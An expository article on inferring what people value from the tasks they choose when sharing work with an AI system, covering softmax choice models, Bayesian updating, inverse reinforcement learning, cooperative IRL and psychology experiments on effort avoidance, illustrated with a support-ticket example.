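# Inferring what people value from the tasks they choose when working with AI

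## How a choice between tasks becomes evidence of a preference

Preference inference means estimating what people want from what they choose. Economists first applied it to purchases, and computer scientists now apply it to driving routes and robot demonstrations. Work that a person shares with an AI system also provides data, because it leaves a record of who took which task.

Suppose a person and an AI system share a queue of customer support tickets, and either can take any ticket. Some tickets are password resets, which take a few minutes, and others are billing disputes, which require a long read through an account history. Over a morning, the person takes one reset after another and leaves the disputes alone. A colleague at the next desk would soon form a view about which tickets the person prefers, and software can compute a comparable estimate from the log.

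Every decision in that log to take, postpone, avoid or hand over a piece of work is a task choice. If the person had told the colleague "I don't mind disputes", that would be a stated preference, which is what a person says they want in a rating, questionnaire, answer or explanation. An inferred preference is an estimate of what a person wants, computed from their choices. Economists use the older term "revealed preference" for this.

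A log records only choices, so inferring preferences from it also requires a measure of utility and a choice rule. Utility is a number that represents how much a person wants an option, all things considered. A choice rule is an assumption about how utilities relate to the probability of each choice.

### The calculation

Most of the work on this subject uses the Boltzmann choice rule, also known as "softmax" in machine learning and "multinomial logit" in economics. If u(a) is the utility of option a, the probability that the person picks it is

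P(a) = exp(β · u(a)) / Σ exp(β · u(b)),

where the sum runs over all the available options b. In words, each option gets a weight equal to the exponential of its utility times a constant, beta, and its probability is its share of the total weight. Beta sets how closely choices track utility. At zero the person picks at random; at very high values the person almost always picks the best option. In between, better options are likelier, and near-ties go either way.

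Suppose now that both kinds of ticket pay the same, that a dispute takes 2 units of effort and a reset takes 1, and that the person's utility is

u = pay − k · effort.

The number k is the utility a person loses per unit of effort. Someone with k = 1 dislikes effort, someone with k = 0 is indifferent to it, and someone with k = −1 enjoys it and so gains utility from it. Because both tickets pay the same, the pay cancels out, and the utility of the easy ticket exceeds that of the hard one by k. With beta set to 1, the probability of choosing the easy ticket is 1 / (1 + exp(−k)), which is 0.731 for k = 1, 0.5 for k = 0 and 0.269 for k = −1.

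That runs from preference to choice. Bayes' rule reverses the direction:

P(k | choice) = P(choice | k) · P(k) / Σ P(choice | j) · P(j),

where j runs over all the candidate values of k. The new belief in a hypothesis is the old belief multiplied by the probability that the hypothesis gave to what happened, rescaled so that the beliefs add up to one. Starting from equal belief in the three hypotheses, the numbers develop as follows.

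| Hypothesis | Probability of an easy choice | Belief at first | After one easy choice | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1, dislikes effort | 0.731 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| k = 0, indifferent | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| k = −1, enjoys effort | 0.269 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.04 |

Choosing the easy ticket once is weak evidence, since even a person who enjoys effort does so more than a quarter of the time. Three easy choices in a row nearly rule out that the person enjoys effort, but leave a fair chance that they are indifferent. One easy and one hard choice would make indifference the most likely, with a probability of 0.39 against 0.31 for each of the other two possibilities.

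A choice is stronger evidence of a preference when the person gives something up to make it. If disputes paid one unit more and the person still chose a reset, belief in k = 1 would rise to 0.56 after that one choice, compared with 0.49 when the pay was equal.

The assumed value of beta, which did not come from the log, matters just as much. The same three resets would raise the belief in k = 1 to 0.87 if beta were 3, but only to 0.38, barely above its starting value, if beta were 0.1.

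### From strict consistency to noisy choice

The economist Paul Samuelson introduced revealed preference in 1938 to study consumers without measuring utility directly. His version did not use probabilities. A shopper who buys one bundle of goods when another was affordable has revealed a preference for the first, and should then never buy the second while the first is affordable. By this standard, choosing a password reset over a billing dispute once would be enough to establish a preference, and choosing the billing dispute from the same two options that afternoon would be inconsistent.

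People offered the same options twice often choose differently. Random utility models account for this by adding a private shock, which the observer cannot see, to the utility u(a) of each ticket. The shock might reflect that the customer's name is familiar or that lunch is in ten minutes. The person always takes the ticket with the highest total. An observer who assumes that the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right) obtains the Boltzmann rule exactly, with beta equal to one divided by the scale of the shocks. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the derivation and trace it to the economist Daniel McFadden's 1973 work. They acknowledge that this distribution is chosen for convenience, since normally distributed shocks would be just as natural but yield no simple formula.

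Another common reading of the same formula attributes the randomness to the person's own mistakes rather than to reasons the observer cannot see. Both readings predict the same behaviour for a single choice, so we cannot tell them apart from the log. The difference still matters for an assistant, which might reasonably help with a mistake but ought to respect a reason it cannot see.

### Sequences of actions

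People usually choose a series of tasks, and their choices have consequences. The computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell addressed this general case in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward over time. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a sequence of a person's actions and estimates the reward that the person pursues.

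The step from one choice to many is to replace the utility of an option by its long-run value:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′).

Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward for action a in situation s, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that this action leads to situation s′, and V(s′) is the value of being in s′, assuming the person keeps choosing in the same way. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. The Boltzmann rule and Bayes' rule then apply as before, with Q in place of u.

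This can reverse a conclusion. Suppose the person must finish one reset and one dispute, one today and one tomorrow, and that a dispute left overnight grows from 2 units of effort to 4 because the customer writes in again. Doing the dispute first takes 3 units in total, while doing it second takes 5. With no discounting, a person with k = 1 does the dispute first with probability 0.88. If we observe that choice and count effort over both days, the probability that the person dislikes effort rises from 0.33 to 0.59. If we count only today's effort, it falls to 0.18, and the result favours the hypothesis that the person enjoys hard work.

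Ng and Russell also found that any observed behaviour is optimal under a large set of reward functions, which always includes a reward of zero everywhere. To choose among them, they used a heuristic that picks the reward function that best separates the observed behaviour from the alternatives. Later methods were probabilistic. In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir put a prior over reward functions and updated it with Boltzmann likelihoods, much as in the ticket example. In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues looked for the distribution over behaviour that fits the data with the fewest additional assumptions, and this also led them to a Boltzmann form.

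The methods work at scale. Rawat and Rust report that Ziebart and colleagues' approach correctly predicted nearly 80% of Pittsburgh taxi drivers' routes in data not used for fitting. The largest application they know of, on Google Maps, fitted a route preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. However, predicting a route doesn't show why the driver took it, since many rewards produce the same routes.

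### How people read one another

The colleague at the next desk seems to do something similar without formulas. Cognitive scientists explain this with an account called inverse planning, in which an observer uses a model of how a roughly rational person plans, given their goals and beliefs, to infer the person's goal from their action.

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum's *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009) puts the account in its standard mathematical form. Participants watched figures move through simple mazes and judged where each figure was heading. In the model, each step carries a small penalty, which is larger for diagonal steps in proportion to their length, and the figure chooses its steps by the softmax rule with a beta parameter. The model then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each goal from the steps taken. Across three experiments, its results came close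 to people's judgements, both those made while the figure was moving and those made in retrospect.

Others have since applied the idea to preferences. Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, had participants rank 47 observed choices by how strongly each one suggested a liking for a particular item. A model that infers preferences by inverting a decision process gave rankings that agreed with theirs. *The naïve utility calculus* added effort as a second unknown. Its model jointly infers how much an agent wants a thing and how much the agent minds the effort of getting it, and it fits human judgements better than a model that infers only goals. The ticket example has the same structure, with pay weighed against effort.

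Recent work has moved from mazes to everyday stories. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (Chen, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) begins with Alice, who walks past Korean and Lebanese food trucks to reach a Mexican one. Onlookers conclude that she knew it was there and prefers it, because the walk would make no sense otherwise. In six experiments with 1,554 participants, Chen and colleagues extended this reasoning to pairs of people and included people's wish to avoid social discomfort. For example, if a couple bite from the same burrito when they could have fetched a knife, observers can infer something about how close they are. Their model captured participants' inferences about desires, surroundings and relationships.

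These experiments compare a model with the judgements of onlookers, who may be wrong about the person they watch. In *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, Ho and Griffiths (2021) write that the assumption of rationality is simply false as a description of how people choose, and that psychologists have documented its failures since the 1970s, but that it describes well how people interpret the choices of others. An AI system built to read a task log as a colleague would may therefore make the same errors as the colleague.

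### When the observer is there to help

In the methods so far, the observer only watches the person act, but on a shared queue the observer also works, and the person knows it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes this as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is, so the robot has to learn it from what the human does.

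The robot therefore does not adopt the human's tastes. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should learn to bring coffee, not to want it. Similarly, an AI system that detects a person's dislike of billing disputes has no reason to start avoiding disputes itself.

People may choose differently when they know an AI will learn from their choice. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a human makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. A robot sees the result and then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. The human values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49, so two staples are the most valuable pair, worth 1.02. But the robot would infer a strong preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each, the pair is worth only 1.00, but the robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human therefore does better by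 making one of each, even though that pair is worth 0.02 less.

Similarly, a support worker who likes disputes only slightly less than resets might still take a dispute now and then so that the AI system does not take them all. A calculation that assumes the worker chooses each ticket without considering the AI system would estimate this preference incorrectly.

An experiment tested the idea on 500 randomly drawn reward functions in a grid navigation task. The robot learned more when the simulated human demonstrated in order to teach than when the human only maximised reward. The experiment also varied the robot's assumption about how rational the human is, the counterpart of beta, and the robot did best at intermediate values. It learns nothing if it expects random behaviour, and if it expects perfection, too many different rewards predict the same path for the human to be able to signal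 the right one. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) later solved larger games of this kind in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, using a method that no longer requires a rational human, and teaching emerged there too.

Simulated humans teach because an algorithm computes that they should, and there is some evidence that real people teach too. Ho and Griffiths describe an experiment in which participants crossed a coloured grid where some tiles lost them points. Some participants were told only to reach the goal, while others were also told to show an observer which colours were safe. Inverse reinforcement learning estimated the point values better from the second group's behaviour. However, these participants were instructed to teach, unlike a busy support worker.

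### What the ticket example takes for granted

The 0.73 probability that the person dislikes effort depends on four assumptions: the AI system knows which tickets the person could have taken, the person knew what each ticket involved, the Boltzmann rule describes how the person chooses, and the person cares only about pay and effort.

The inference can go wrong if the system is mistaken about which options the person had. If only senior staff can take disputes and this person is a junior, a reset is the only possible choice. Every hypothesis then gives it a probability of 1, and the beliefs should stay at a third each no matter how many resets the person does. A system that doesn't account for the restriction moves to 0.73 after three resets. On a shared queue, the AI system can cause the problem itself by taking disputes as they arrive and then counting the person's resets as evidence of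 a preference. Chen and colleagues make the same point with their burrito example. If the truck is about to shut, sharing may be the only way for both people to eat, so it is weak evidence of how close they are. Earlier tests of inverse planning mostly avoided the issue by fixing the options in advance. Chen and colleagues had a language model propose what else the pair might have done, which suits open-ended situations but makes the inference depend on the quality of those proposals.

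As for beliefs, suppose misleading subject lines make the person mistake disputes for resets and resets for disputes. A person with k = 1 will then pick the truly hard ticket 73% of the time, and after three such picks the calculation will point just as strongly to someone who enjoys effort. Baker and colleagues assume that the figure in the maze sees the whole maze. Economists often make a comparable assumption, called rational expectations, that people's beliefs about the consequences of their actions match the true probabilities. When the reward is known, beliefs can be inferred from choices instead. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players that assumes the server wants to win the game and uses the choice of serve to estimate what the server believes about the chances. This approach doesn't work on a support desk, where the reward is what we are trying to infer.

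The choice rule allows for random errors but not systematic ones. Some people, for example, work from the top of the list whatever tasks are there. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, who consider questions such as which jobs a person would find rewarding, also point to poor planning and to people abandoning plans as the time to act approaches.

Lastly, the utility function may leave out something the person values. Suppose that customers with password problems usually write back to say thank you, that people with billing disputes do not, and that being thanked adds one unit of utility for a person who is indifferent to effort. That person chooses password resets with probability 0.731, the same as someone who dislikes effort, so observing more choices between the same two kinds of ticket would not reveal the mistake.

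An observer can also misread a choice by ignoring effort. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) contains a formal model of a person who either accepts an AI system's answer or solves the problem alone. Solving the problem takes effort, so a rational person may accept the AI system's answer even when their own is more likely to be right. An observer who ignored effort would infer from each acceptance that the person thinks the AI system is more accurate. Ignoring ability can also mislead an observer, because a person who tends to fail at billing disputes and a person who merely finds them tiresome can leave the same log.

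## Telling effort, difficulty, ability and enjoyment apart

Two support workers with identical logs may need different things from an AI system that shares their queue. One who often fails at disputes might welcome training or a second opinion, while one who only finds them tiresome would probably rather hand them over. Psychologists who study mental effort also have to tell such people apart, and their experiments show how much work this requires.

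### Terms

Task demand is the load that a task's design places on whoever does it. A dispute requires the worker, whether a veteran or a trainee, to compare several invoices and keep the differences in mind, while a reset requires a few clicks. Difficulty is how likely a particular person is to struggle or fail at the task. If the veteran fails at one dispute in ten and the trainee at five in ten, disputes are more difficult for the trainee. The two workers differ in ability, which is what a person can do when trying their hardest.

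Effort is what a person puts in. A trainee can read the whole account history or skim the last message and guess, and the demand of the ticket is the same either way. Effort cost is the utility a person loses by exerting effort, which was k per unit in the ticket example. Two trainees may read the same history with equal care, but one would happily do another ticket at the same pay and the other would want more.

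People can enjoy a task for the effort it takes or for its content. Effort adds to a task's value for someone who enjoys exertion, so they should like other demanding work too. But someone who enjoys disputes because they resemble detective stories may not enjoy working on an equally demanding spreadsheet.

Designers of AI systems often estimate difficulty by averaging many people's performance. In *On the Perception of Difficulty*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues looked at ten images from a public dataset and found some that people had classified equally well but with very different confidence. They argue that average performance on an item cannot show how hard an individual finds it. Likewise, a support team's overall failure rate is a poor guide to whether one worker expects to fail.

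### Two people with the same log

Suppose that a solved ticket pays 2.5 and an unsolved one pays nothing. Ana solves 90% of both kinds of ticket and dislikes effort, with k = 1. Ben is indifferent to effort, with k = 0, but expects to solve 90% of resets and only 50% of disputes. As before, a dispute takes 2 units of effort and a reset takes 1, and beta is 1. For either of them, the utility of a reset exceeds that of a dispute by

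pay · (p_reset − p_dispute) + k · (2 − 1),

where p is the expected chance of solving the ticket. For Ana this is 0 + 1 = 1, and for Ben it is 2.5 · 0.4 + 0 = 1. Both therefore choose the reset with probability 0.731.

The two influences can also cancel out. Someone who enjoys effort (k = −1) but shares Ben's expectations gets a difference of zero, so they take each kind of ticket half the time and appear not to care either way.

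To separate Ana from Ben, something about the tickets has to change.

| Terms | Ana's probability of choosing a reset | Ben's |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 for each solved ticket | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| 5 for each solved ticket | 0.731 | 0.881 |
| 2.5 for each ticket attempted, solved or not | 0.731 | 0.5 |
| Help that raises Ben's success on disputes to 90% | 0.731 | 0.5 |
| Practice | 0.622 | 0.622 |

Paying for attempts removes Ben's reason to avoid disputes but not Ana's. Even so, the evidence accumulates slowly. If we start from even odds and see seven resets in ten choices on these terms, the probability that we are watching Ana rises only to 0.69. Fifteen resets in twenty choices would raise it to 0.93, but only to 0.78 under doubled pay, because Ana's and Ben's predicted behaviour differs less in that case.

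Help with disputes works as a test only if it doesn't change how much effort the disputes take. A template that improves Ben's answers might also save Ana the reading, and then she would take more disputes too.

Practice has the same weakness. In the last row, we assume that practice raises Ben's success rate on disputes to 70% and reduces Ana's effort per dispute from 2 units to 1.5. Their choices change by the same amount, so we also need the record of solved tickets to tell the two effects apart, because it improves for Ben and stays flat for Ana.

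That record contains only the disputes Ben took, probably the ones he thought he could solve, and his choices depend on how well he expects to do rather than how well he would do. His choices may also reflect how long tasks take. *Wagers for work*, a study of the costs of mental work, counts time on task as an external cost, separate from the cost of the mental operations themselves. A worker who takes resets because they are quick may not mind hard thinking.

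### Choosing between two decks

*Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand* (Kool, McGuire and colleagues, 2010) tests whether people avoid mental effort for its own sake, which earlier writers had mostly assumed. In its demand selection task, a participant sees two decks of cards and draws from either one, 500 times. Each card shows a number. If the number is blue, the participant says whether it is less than five, and if it is purple, whether it is even. In one deck, the colour matches that of the previous card 90% of the time, so the participant can usually keep using the same rule. In the other deck, it matches only 10% of the time, so the participant usually has to switch. The experimenters do not mention this difference.

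The 43 participants drew from the easier deck 68% of the time, and 36 of them chose it more than half the time. They had no reason to hurry, since Kool and colleagues had told them that the session would last an hour however fast they worked. Fear of mistakes is not a good explanation either. Participants made errors on 1.7% of cards from the easier deck and 2.6% from the harder one, a far smaller gap than Ben's 10% and 50%. Fourteen participants made more errors on the easier deck, and they still chose it 80% of the time.

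The twelve participants who said they had never noticed that one deck switched more still chose the easier deck 71% of the time, so they were probably not trying to please the experimenters. Awareness may strengthen the effect, however. *Is it cognitive effort you measure?*, which compares three effort tasks, cites some evidence that people who notice the difference avoid the harder option more.

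Kool and colleagues found the same bias with subtraction problems. Sixteen participants chose problems that needed no carrying 73% of the time. Among choices made before the first error in each run, the figure was 62%, still above chance. Avoiding errors may therefore explain some of the preference, but not all of it.

A much larger study with 811 participants, *The transdiagnostic structure of mental effort avoidance*, found that people chose the less demanding option 65% of the time. People with a higher IQ avoided the more demanding option slightly more often (a correlation of 0.21). If people avoided demanding work mainly because they were bad at it, we would expect those with a higher IQ to avoid it less.

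The demand selection task does not measure how much someone dislikes effort. Someone who picks the easier deck 68% of the time may dislike switching a little and choose consistently, or dislike it a lot and choose erratically. Under the Boltzmann rule, the percentage determines only the product of beta and the difference in utility.

### Putting a price on effort

Effort discounting measures the cost of effort in money. *What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?* (Westbrook, Kester and Braver, 2013) introduced the method with a memory task called the n-back. Letters appear one after another, and the participant indicates whether the current letter matches the one n places earlier. The participant has to remember only the previous letter at 1-back, but the last four at 4-back, updating them each time a new letter appears.

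Participants first practise every level, which the experimenters refer to by colour so that the level numbers don't suggest dollar values. They then choose between repeating a harder level for $2 and repeating 1-back for $1. After each choice, the pay for 1-back falls if they picked it and rises if they picked the harder level. The first change is 50 cents, and each later change is half the one before. After six choices, the pay for 1-back is close to the amount at which the person finds both offers equally good.

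Suppose someone can earn $2 for the harder level but would accept 1-back instead for anything above 80 cents. They accept $1.00, refuse 50 and then 75 cents, accept 88 and then 81 cents, and refuse 78 cents, which leaves the offer at about 80 cents. The $2 is therefore worth 80 cents to them, a subjective value of 0.40, and they would give up $1.20 to avoid the extra effort.

Westbrook and colleagues tested 25 younger and 25 older adults. On average, an offer of $2 to do the 4-back task was worth 98 cents to the younger group and 40 cents to the older group.

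This method handles Ben's case well, because Westbrook and colleagues told participants that payment depended on keeping up their effort, not on their score, which is like paying for each ticket attempted. Value still fell with each level after the researchers controlled for accuracy and speed. The comparison between age groups is stronger evidence, because older adults were about as accurate at 3-back as younger adults were at 4-back, yet they placed a lower value on doing it. So two people can perform equally well but differ in how much they mind the effort.

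Westbrook and colleagues say they cannot rule out that the older participants cared less about the money. People may also dislike doing badly even when it has no consequences. In a second experiment, participants who said their decisions depended on whether they could get a high score tended to discount effort more.

In the second experiment, 3-back reduced the value of a $1 offer by 40 cents and of a $5 offer by $1.93, close to 40% in both cases. This doesn't fit the formula in the ticket example, which subtracts the same cost whatever the pay. It also weakens the table's test of doubling the pay. If Ana's effort cost grows in proportion to her pay, doubling the pay strengthens her preference for resets just as it does Ben's, though paying for attempts still separates them.

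Many models of effort discounting therefore multiply instead of subtracting. Cuevas Rivera, Strobel and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Dynamic Allocation of Effort in a Sequential Task Using Discounting Models*, estimated one parameter for effort and another for uncertainty. In one version of their model, a reward V that requires effort ε is worth

V / (1 + κ_ε · ε),

and a reward that arrives with probability p is worth

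V / (1 + κ_p · (1 − p)/p).

Higher values of κ_ε and κ_p mean that the person marks rewards down more steeply for effort and for uncertainty.

The 55 participants earned 20 cents if they collected five points within ten turns. On each turn, they could sort five-digit numbers and earn a point if they got the order right, or sort single digits and earn a point half the time. The researchers adjusted the time limit until each participant sorted the five-digit numbers correctly about 90% of the time, which kept differences in ability small.

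A single choice between these options could not reveal both the effort discount parameter (κ_ε) and the probability discount parameter (κ_p). The researchers set the effort of the hard option at 4, and the easy option pays off with probability 0.5, so the two discounts are equal for any pair of values in which κ_p is four times κ_ε. A run of ten turns is more informative because a person can wait to see whether luck makes the effort unnecessary. The model accounted for the different points at which participants chose to exert themselves.

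Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, adapted effort discounting to people working with an AI system. Their 76 participants solved mazes with a simulated AI that suggested an exit. Participants chose between earning 100 credits with only the suggestion and earning fewer credits with an explanation as well, and the smaller amount changed with each choice. The credits they gave up measured how much they valued the explanation. Explanations were worth about 17 credits more in medium mazes than in easy ones, and highlights drawn on the maze were worth about 19 credits more than written explanations.

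In this experiment, though, Vasconcelos and colleagues paid for correct answers. Participants might give up credits to save effort, like Ana, or to be right more often, like Ben, and we can't tell which from the number of credits they give up. Pay alone can change behaviour: in another of their experiments, participants accepted fewer of the AI's wrong suggestions when a correct maze earned 50 cents instead of one cent.

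### People who prefer the harder task

Westbrook and colleagues never offered a harder level for less money than 1-back, so a participant who found 1-back dull and would have accepted less money to do 2-back couldn't show that preference. The researchers acknowledged this and suggested starting from equal pay.

Zerna, Scheffel and colleagues (2023), in *Need for Cognition is associated with a preference for higher task load*, built a method to measure how much a person values each level of a task. Their 116 participants, aged 18 to 30 and mostly women, practised four levels of the n-back. They then saw every pair of levels three times and said which they would rather do if both paid €1. The level a participant picked at least twice became the one with adjustable pay, while the other stayed at €2, and the procedure continued as in Westbrook and colleagues' experiment. A level's overall value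 is its average across all pairs, so a value of 1 means the person preferred it to every other level.

Of the 116 participants, 71 preferred the easiest level, 1-back. Another 40 preferred a harder level: 18 chose 2-back, 9 chose 3-back and 13 chose 4-back. The remaining five had no clear favourite. Westbrook and colleagues' procedure would, by definition, have given 1-back the highest value for all 116.

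When asked about their main motive, 35% of participants said they wanted to avoid effort, 22% wanted a challenge, 11% wanted to avoid boredom and 4% wanted to relax. The rest gave other reasons, including one who, in a version of Ben's worry, did not want to perform poorly while being paid.

Zerna and colleagues also looked for a link with Need for Cognition, a questionnaire measure of how far people say they seek out and enjoy demanding thinking. They split participants at the median score and, in a planned test, found no reliable difference in how value changed from 1-back to 3-back. In an unplanned analysis, people above the median valued 4-back more, by 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they used the full range of scores, the significance test supported a link between the trait and the level people valued, but the Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit each hypothesis, supported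 no link. High scorers described the harder levels as less taxing and less unpleasant, but the evidence from choices is weaker than the paper's title suggests.

The 40 people who preferred a harder level deserve some scrutiny too, because similar preferences in earlier experiments by Kool and colleagues may not have been about difficulty. A few participants in the first two experiments seemed to seek out the harder option, but Kool and colleagues suspected that these people simply liked a particular colour or side of the screen. In a third experiment, they changed the options' appearance and position from run to run, eight times in all, and none of the 37 participants strongly favoured the harder option. The lowest rate of easy choices was 37%. In the first two experiments, 6 of 67 participants had fallen below that rate, and Kool and colleagues put the chance of finding no such person among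 the next 37 at about 3%.

Zerna and colleagues gave each level the same colour throughout, so participants who chose 4-back could in principle have been choosing it because they liked green. They also asked participants to choose realistically but did not pay out the sums on offer. Still, participants knew each level from practice, and more than a fifth said they wanted a challenge. The type of task may also matter, since switching between odd-or-even and high-or-low judgements offers little to enjoy, while a harder memory task can feel like a game. A minority of people probably do like demanding work, but the estimate of a third is uncertain.

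### The effort paradox

People climb mountains when they could take a cable car, and play chess when they could watch television. Psychologists call this the effort paradox because people generally tend to avoid effort. Dreisbach and Jurczyk (2021), in *The role of objective and subjective effort costs in voluntary task choice*, considered two explanations. A trained climber may need less effort than other people to climb the same mountain, or may need just as much and not mind it.

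One study gave 100 students an easy task, saying whether a letter is nearer to A or to Z, and a harder one, saying whether a number is prime. The computer assigned the task on half the trials, and the participant chose it on the other half. The assigned trials showed how much slower each person was on the prime-number task, regardless of preference. An effort discounting procedure then measured how much money each person would give up to avoid that task.

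The less the prime numbers slowed people down, the more often they switched to them voluntarily (standardised coefficient −0.62). The discounting score added almost nothing to the prediction (−0.05). In a second experiment, with another 100 students and different tasks in the discounting procedure, the coefficients were −0.54 and −0.20, the latter only just significant. So most of those who chose the "hard" task seem to have done so because it was not very hard for them, and a few were faster at it than at the easy one. Pay may also have influenced their choices, since participants made about twice as many errors on prime numbers and earned no points for an error.

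Randez and Hélie (2024), in *The roles of intrinsic motivation and capability-related factors in cognitive effort-based decision-making*, set the difficulty separately for each of 38 students, who judged whether two crossed lines were the same length. An algorithm made the lines more alike until each student's accuracy fell to a set level, which was lower for the hard version of the task than for the easy one. The students then chose between the two versions, each with a success rate that was roughly the same for everyone. Effort still put some students off and attracted others, and differences in ability cannot easily explain that variation. Ability could still explain part of the avoidance, since everyone failed more often on the hard version.

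What looks like a dislike of effort may also be a dislike of one type of task. In a later experiment, reported in *Unraveling the Influence of Task Designs and Intrinsic Motivation in Effort-based Decision-Making*, Randez and Hélie offered 98 students a memory task, a motor task and a hybrid of the two, each at two levels of demand. They compared each student's choices with twelve possible patterns. The choices of 21 students followed how well they had performed, and those of 29 followed the type of task. The other 48 did not clearly fit any of the patterns, though many favoured or avoided one particular task.

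From their choices alone, we would have described two of these students in the same way, because both liked the hybrid task most and the memory task least. Their performance records suggest different explanations. One had done worst on the hybrid and best on memory, which fits a preference for whatever was most challenging. The other had also done worst on the hybrid but best on the motor task, so a simple liking for certain types of task fits this student's choices better.

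Even a genuine taste for demanding work can have more than one source. In *Need for cognition moderates the relief of avoiding cognitive effort* (Gheza, Kool and Pourtois, 2023), participants gambled for a few cents and had to do arithmetic whenever they lost. They enjoyed winning more when it spared them hard arithmetic rather than easy arithmetic. This relief was smaller for people with a high Need for Cognition. Gheza and colleagues point out that such people may find effort less unpleasant, or may find it just as unpleasant but get something in return. Both kinds of people would make the same choices, but an assistant that took over the hard work would deprive the second kind of something they value.

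That return may be learning. Randez and Hélie describe a theory in which the reward comes from the experience of gaining knowledge and skill. On this theory, people are attracted by learning progress, the rate at which they are getting better, so a task offers them nothing if it is far too hard or if they have already mastered it.

This motive could show up in a log as someone choosing a task less often after getting better at it. Suppose that Ben's success rate on disputes is 50% and rising quickly, and that the feeling of improvement is worth 1 unit of utility per dispute. That offsets his expected loss of pay, so he takes disputes half the time. Later his success rate levels off at 80%, the feeling fades, and he takes disputes 44% of the time. Someone who cared only about pay would take disputes more often as their success rate rose, going from 27% of the time to 44%.

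### What an AI system needs to know before it names a motive

An AI system on the support desk would have to rule out other explanations before it could report that a worker dislikes effort. To rule out fear of failure, it would need the worker's success rate on assigned tickets, as in Dreisbach and Jurczyk's experiment, and ideally some choices where pay didn't depend on success. It could also ask the worker how many disputes they expect to solve. To rule out impatience, it would need hard and easy tickets that take about equally long. To tell a dislike of effort from a dislike of billing, it would need a second kind of demanding work.

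To account for boredom, a system has to consider the order of choices. Suppose that each reset Ana has just done in a row lowers the utility of doing another by 0.2. She chooses a reset with probability 0.731 at the start of the day, 0.5 after five in a row and 0.269 after ten. A system that ignored the order would average these probabilities and infer that she cares little about effort, while one that used only her choices after long runs of resets would infer that she loves hard work. A worker who finds disputes dull from the outset is harder to recognise. Offering unfamiliar disputes that are just as demanding would help, because novelty relieves boredom but doesn't reduce a dislike of effort.

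A working support desk will rarely supply all of this, so the system has to fill the gaps with assumptions. Assuming that nobody enjoys effort, for example, would have misdescribed up to 40 of Zerna and colleagues' 116 participants. It is safer to claim less. "Takes resets nearly three times in four when we pay per solved ticket" is true of both Ana and Ben, and it is enough to predict their next choice on the same terms, but not to decide whether to offer training or take the disputes away.

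## Models of imperfect choice and the limits of inference from choices

Most of the ticket examples so far set beta to 1, but an AI system has to estimate beta, which measures how consistently a worker chooses. As with the two decks of cards, choices at equal pay aren't enough to do this, because the probability of choosing a reset, 1 / (1 + exp(−β · k)), depends only on the product of beta and k. No number of choices at equal pay would distinguish a worker with k = 1 and beta = 1 from one with k = 2 and beta = 0.5, because both take resets 73.1% of the time.

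This is a problem of identifiability, which means whether unlimited data of a given kind would single out one answer. Here, data on choices between tasks that pay different amounts would do so. If a dispute pays d more than a reset, the worker chooses the reset with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (k − d))), which differs between the two workers.

| Extra pay for a dispute | k = 1, beta = 1 | k = 2, beta = 0.5 |
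|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.622 |
| 2 | 0.269 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.119 | 0.378 |

The extra pay at which a worker becomes indifferent equals k, and how quickly the choice probability changes with pay gives beta. Effort-discounting studies estimate this point of indifference, so they can measure in money how much workers want to avoid effort, which can't be done by only counting how often they choose the easy task.

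Choices still don't determine the overall scale of a person's utilities, because doubling every utility, including that of pay, and halving beta leaves the predicted choices unchanged. This doesn't matter for an assistant that serves one person, since the relative sizes of that person's utilities stay the same, but it makes comparing people harder. Choices can show that one worker would give up two units of pay to avoid a dispute and another only one, but this may be because the first worker cares less about money rather than dislikes disputes more.

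Beta may also change over the day. Suppose a worker with k = 1 gets tired after lunch and beta falls from 1 to 0.5. The share of resets then drops from 73% to 62%. A system that keeps beta at 1 would estimate k at about 0.5, as if the worker minded effort only half as much when tired.

### Rewards that predict the same choices until something changes

Sequences of choices are ambiguous in another way. In the earlier two-day problem, a dispute left overnight grows. For a worker with k = 1, the total burden is 3 units if the dispute is done first and 5 if it is done second.

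A colleague finds a grown dispute no more work than a fresh one, at 2 units, but feels guilty about leaving a customer waiting, which adds another 2 units. With 1 unit for the reset, doing the dispute second comes to 5 units for the colleague, as it does for the first worker. Both workers do the dispute first with probability 0.88, however many pairs of days we watch. Then the firm stops customers from writing in again overnight, so disputes no longer grow. The first worker now faces 3 units either way and does the dispute first half the time, while the colleague still feels guilty and still does it first with probability 0.88.

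Rawat and Rust give the general form of the problem. Suppose a function h assigns a number to each situation. Adding γ times the expected h of the next situation to the reward, and subtracting the h of the present one, leaves behaviour in that environment unchanged, whatever h is. In the example, h is −2 when a grown dispute is waiting and zero otherwise. The original and modified rewards can still lead to different behaviour if the consequences of actions change.

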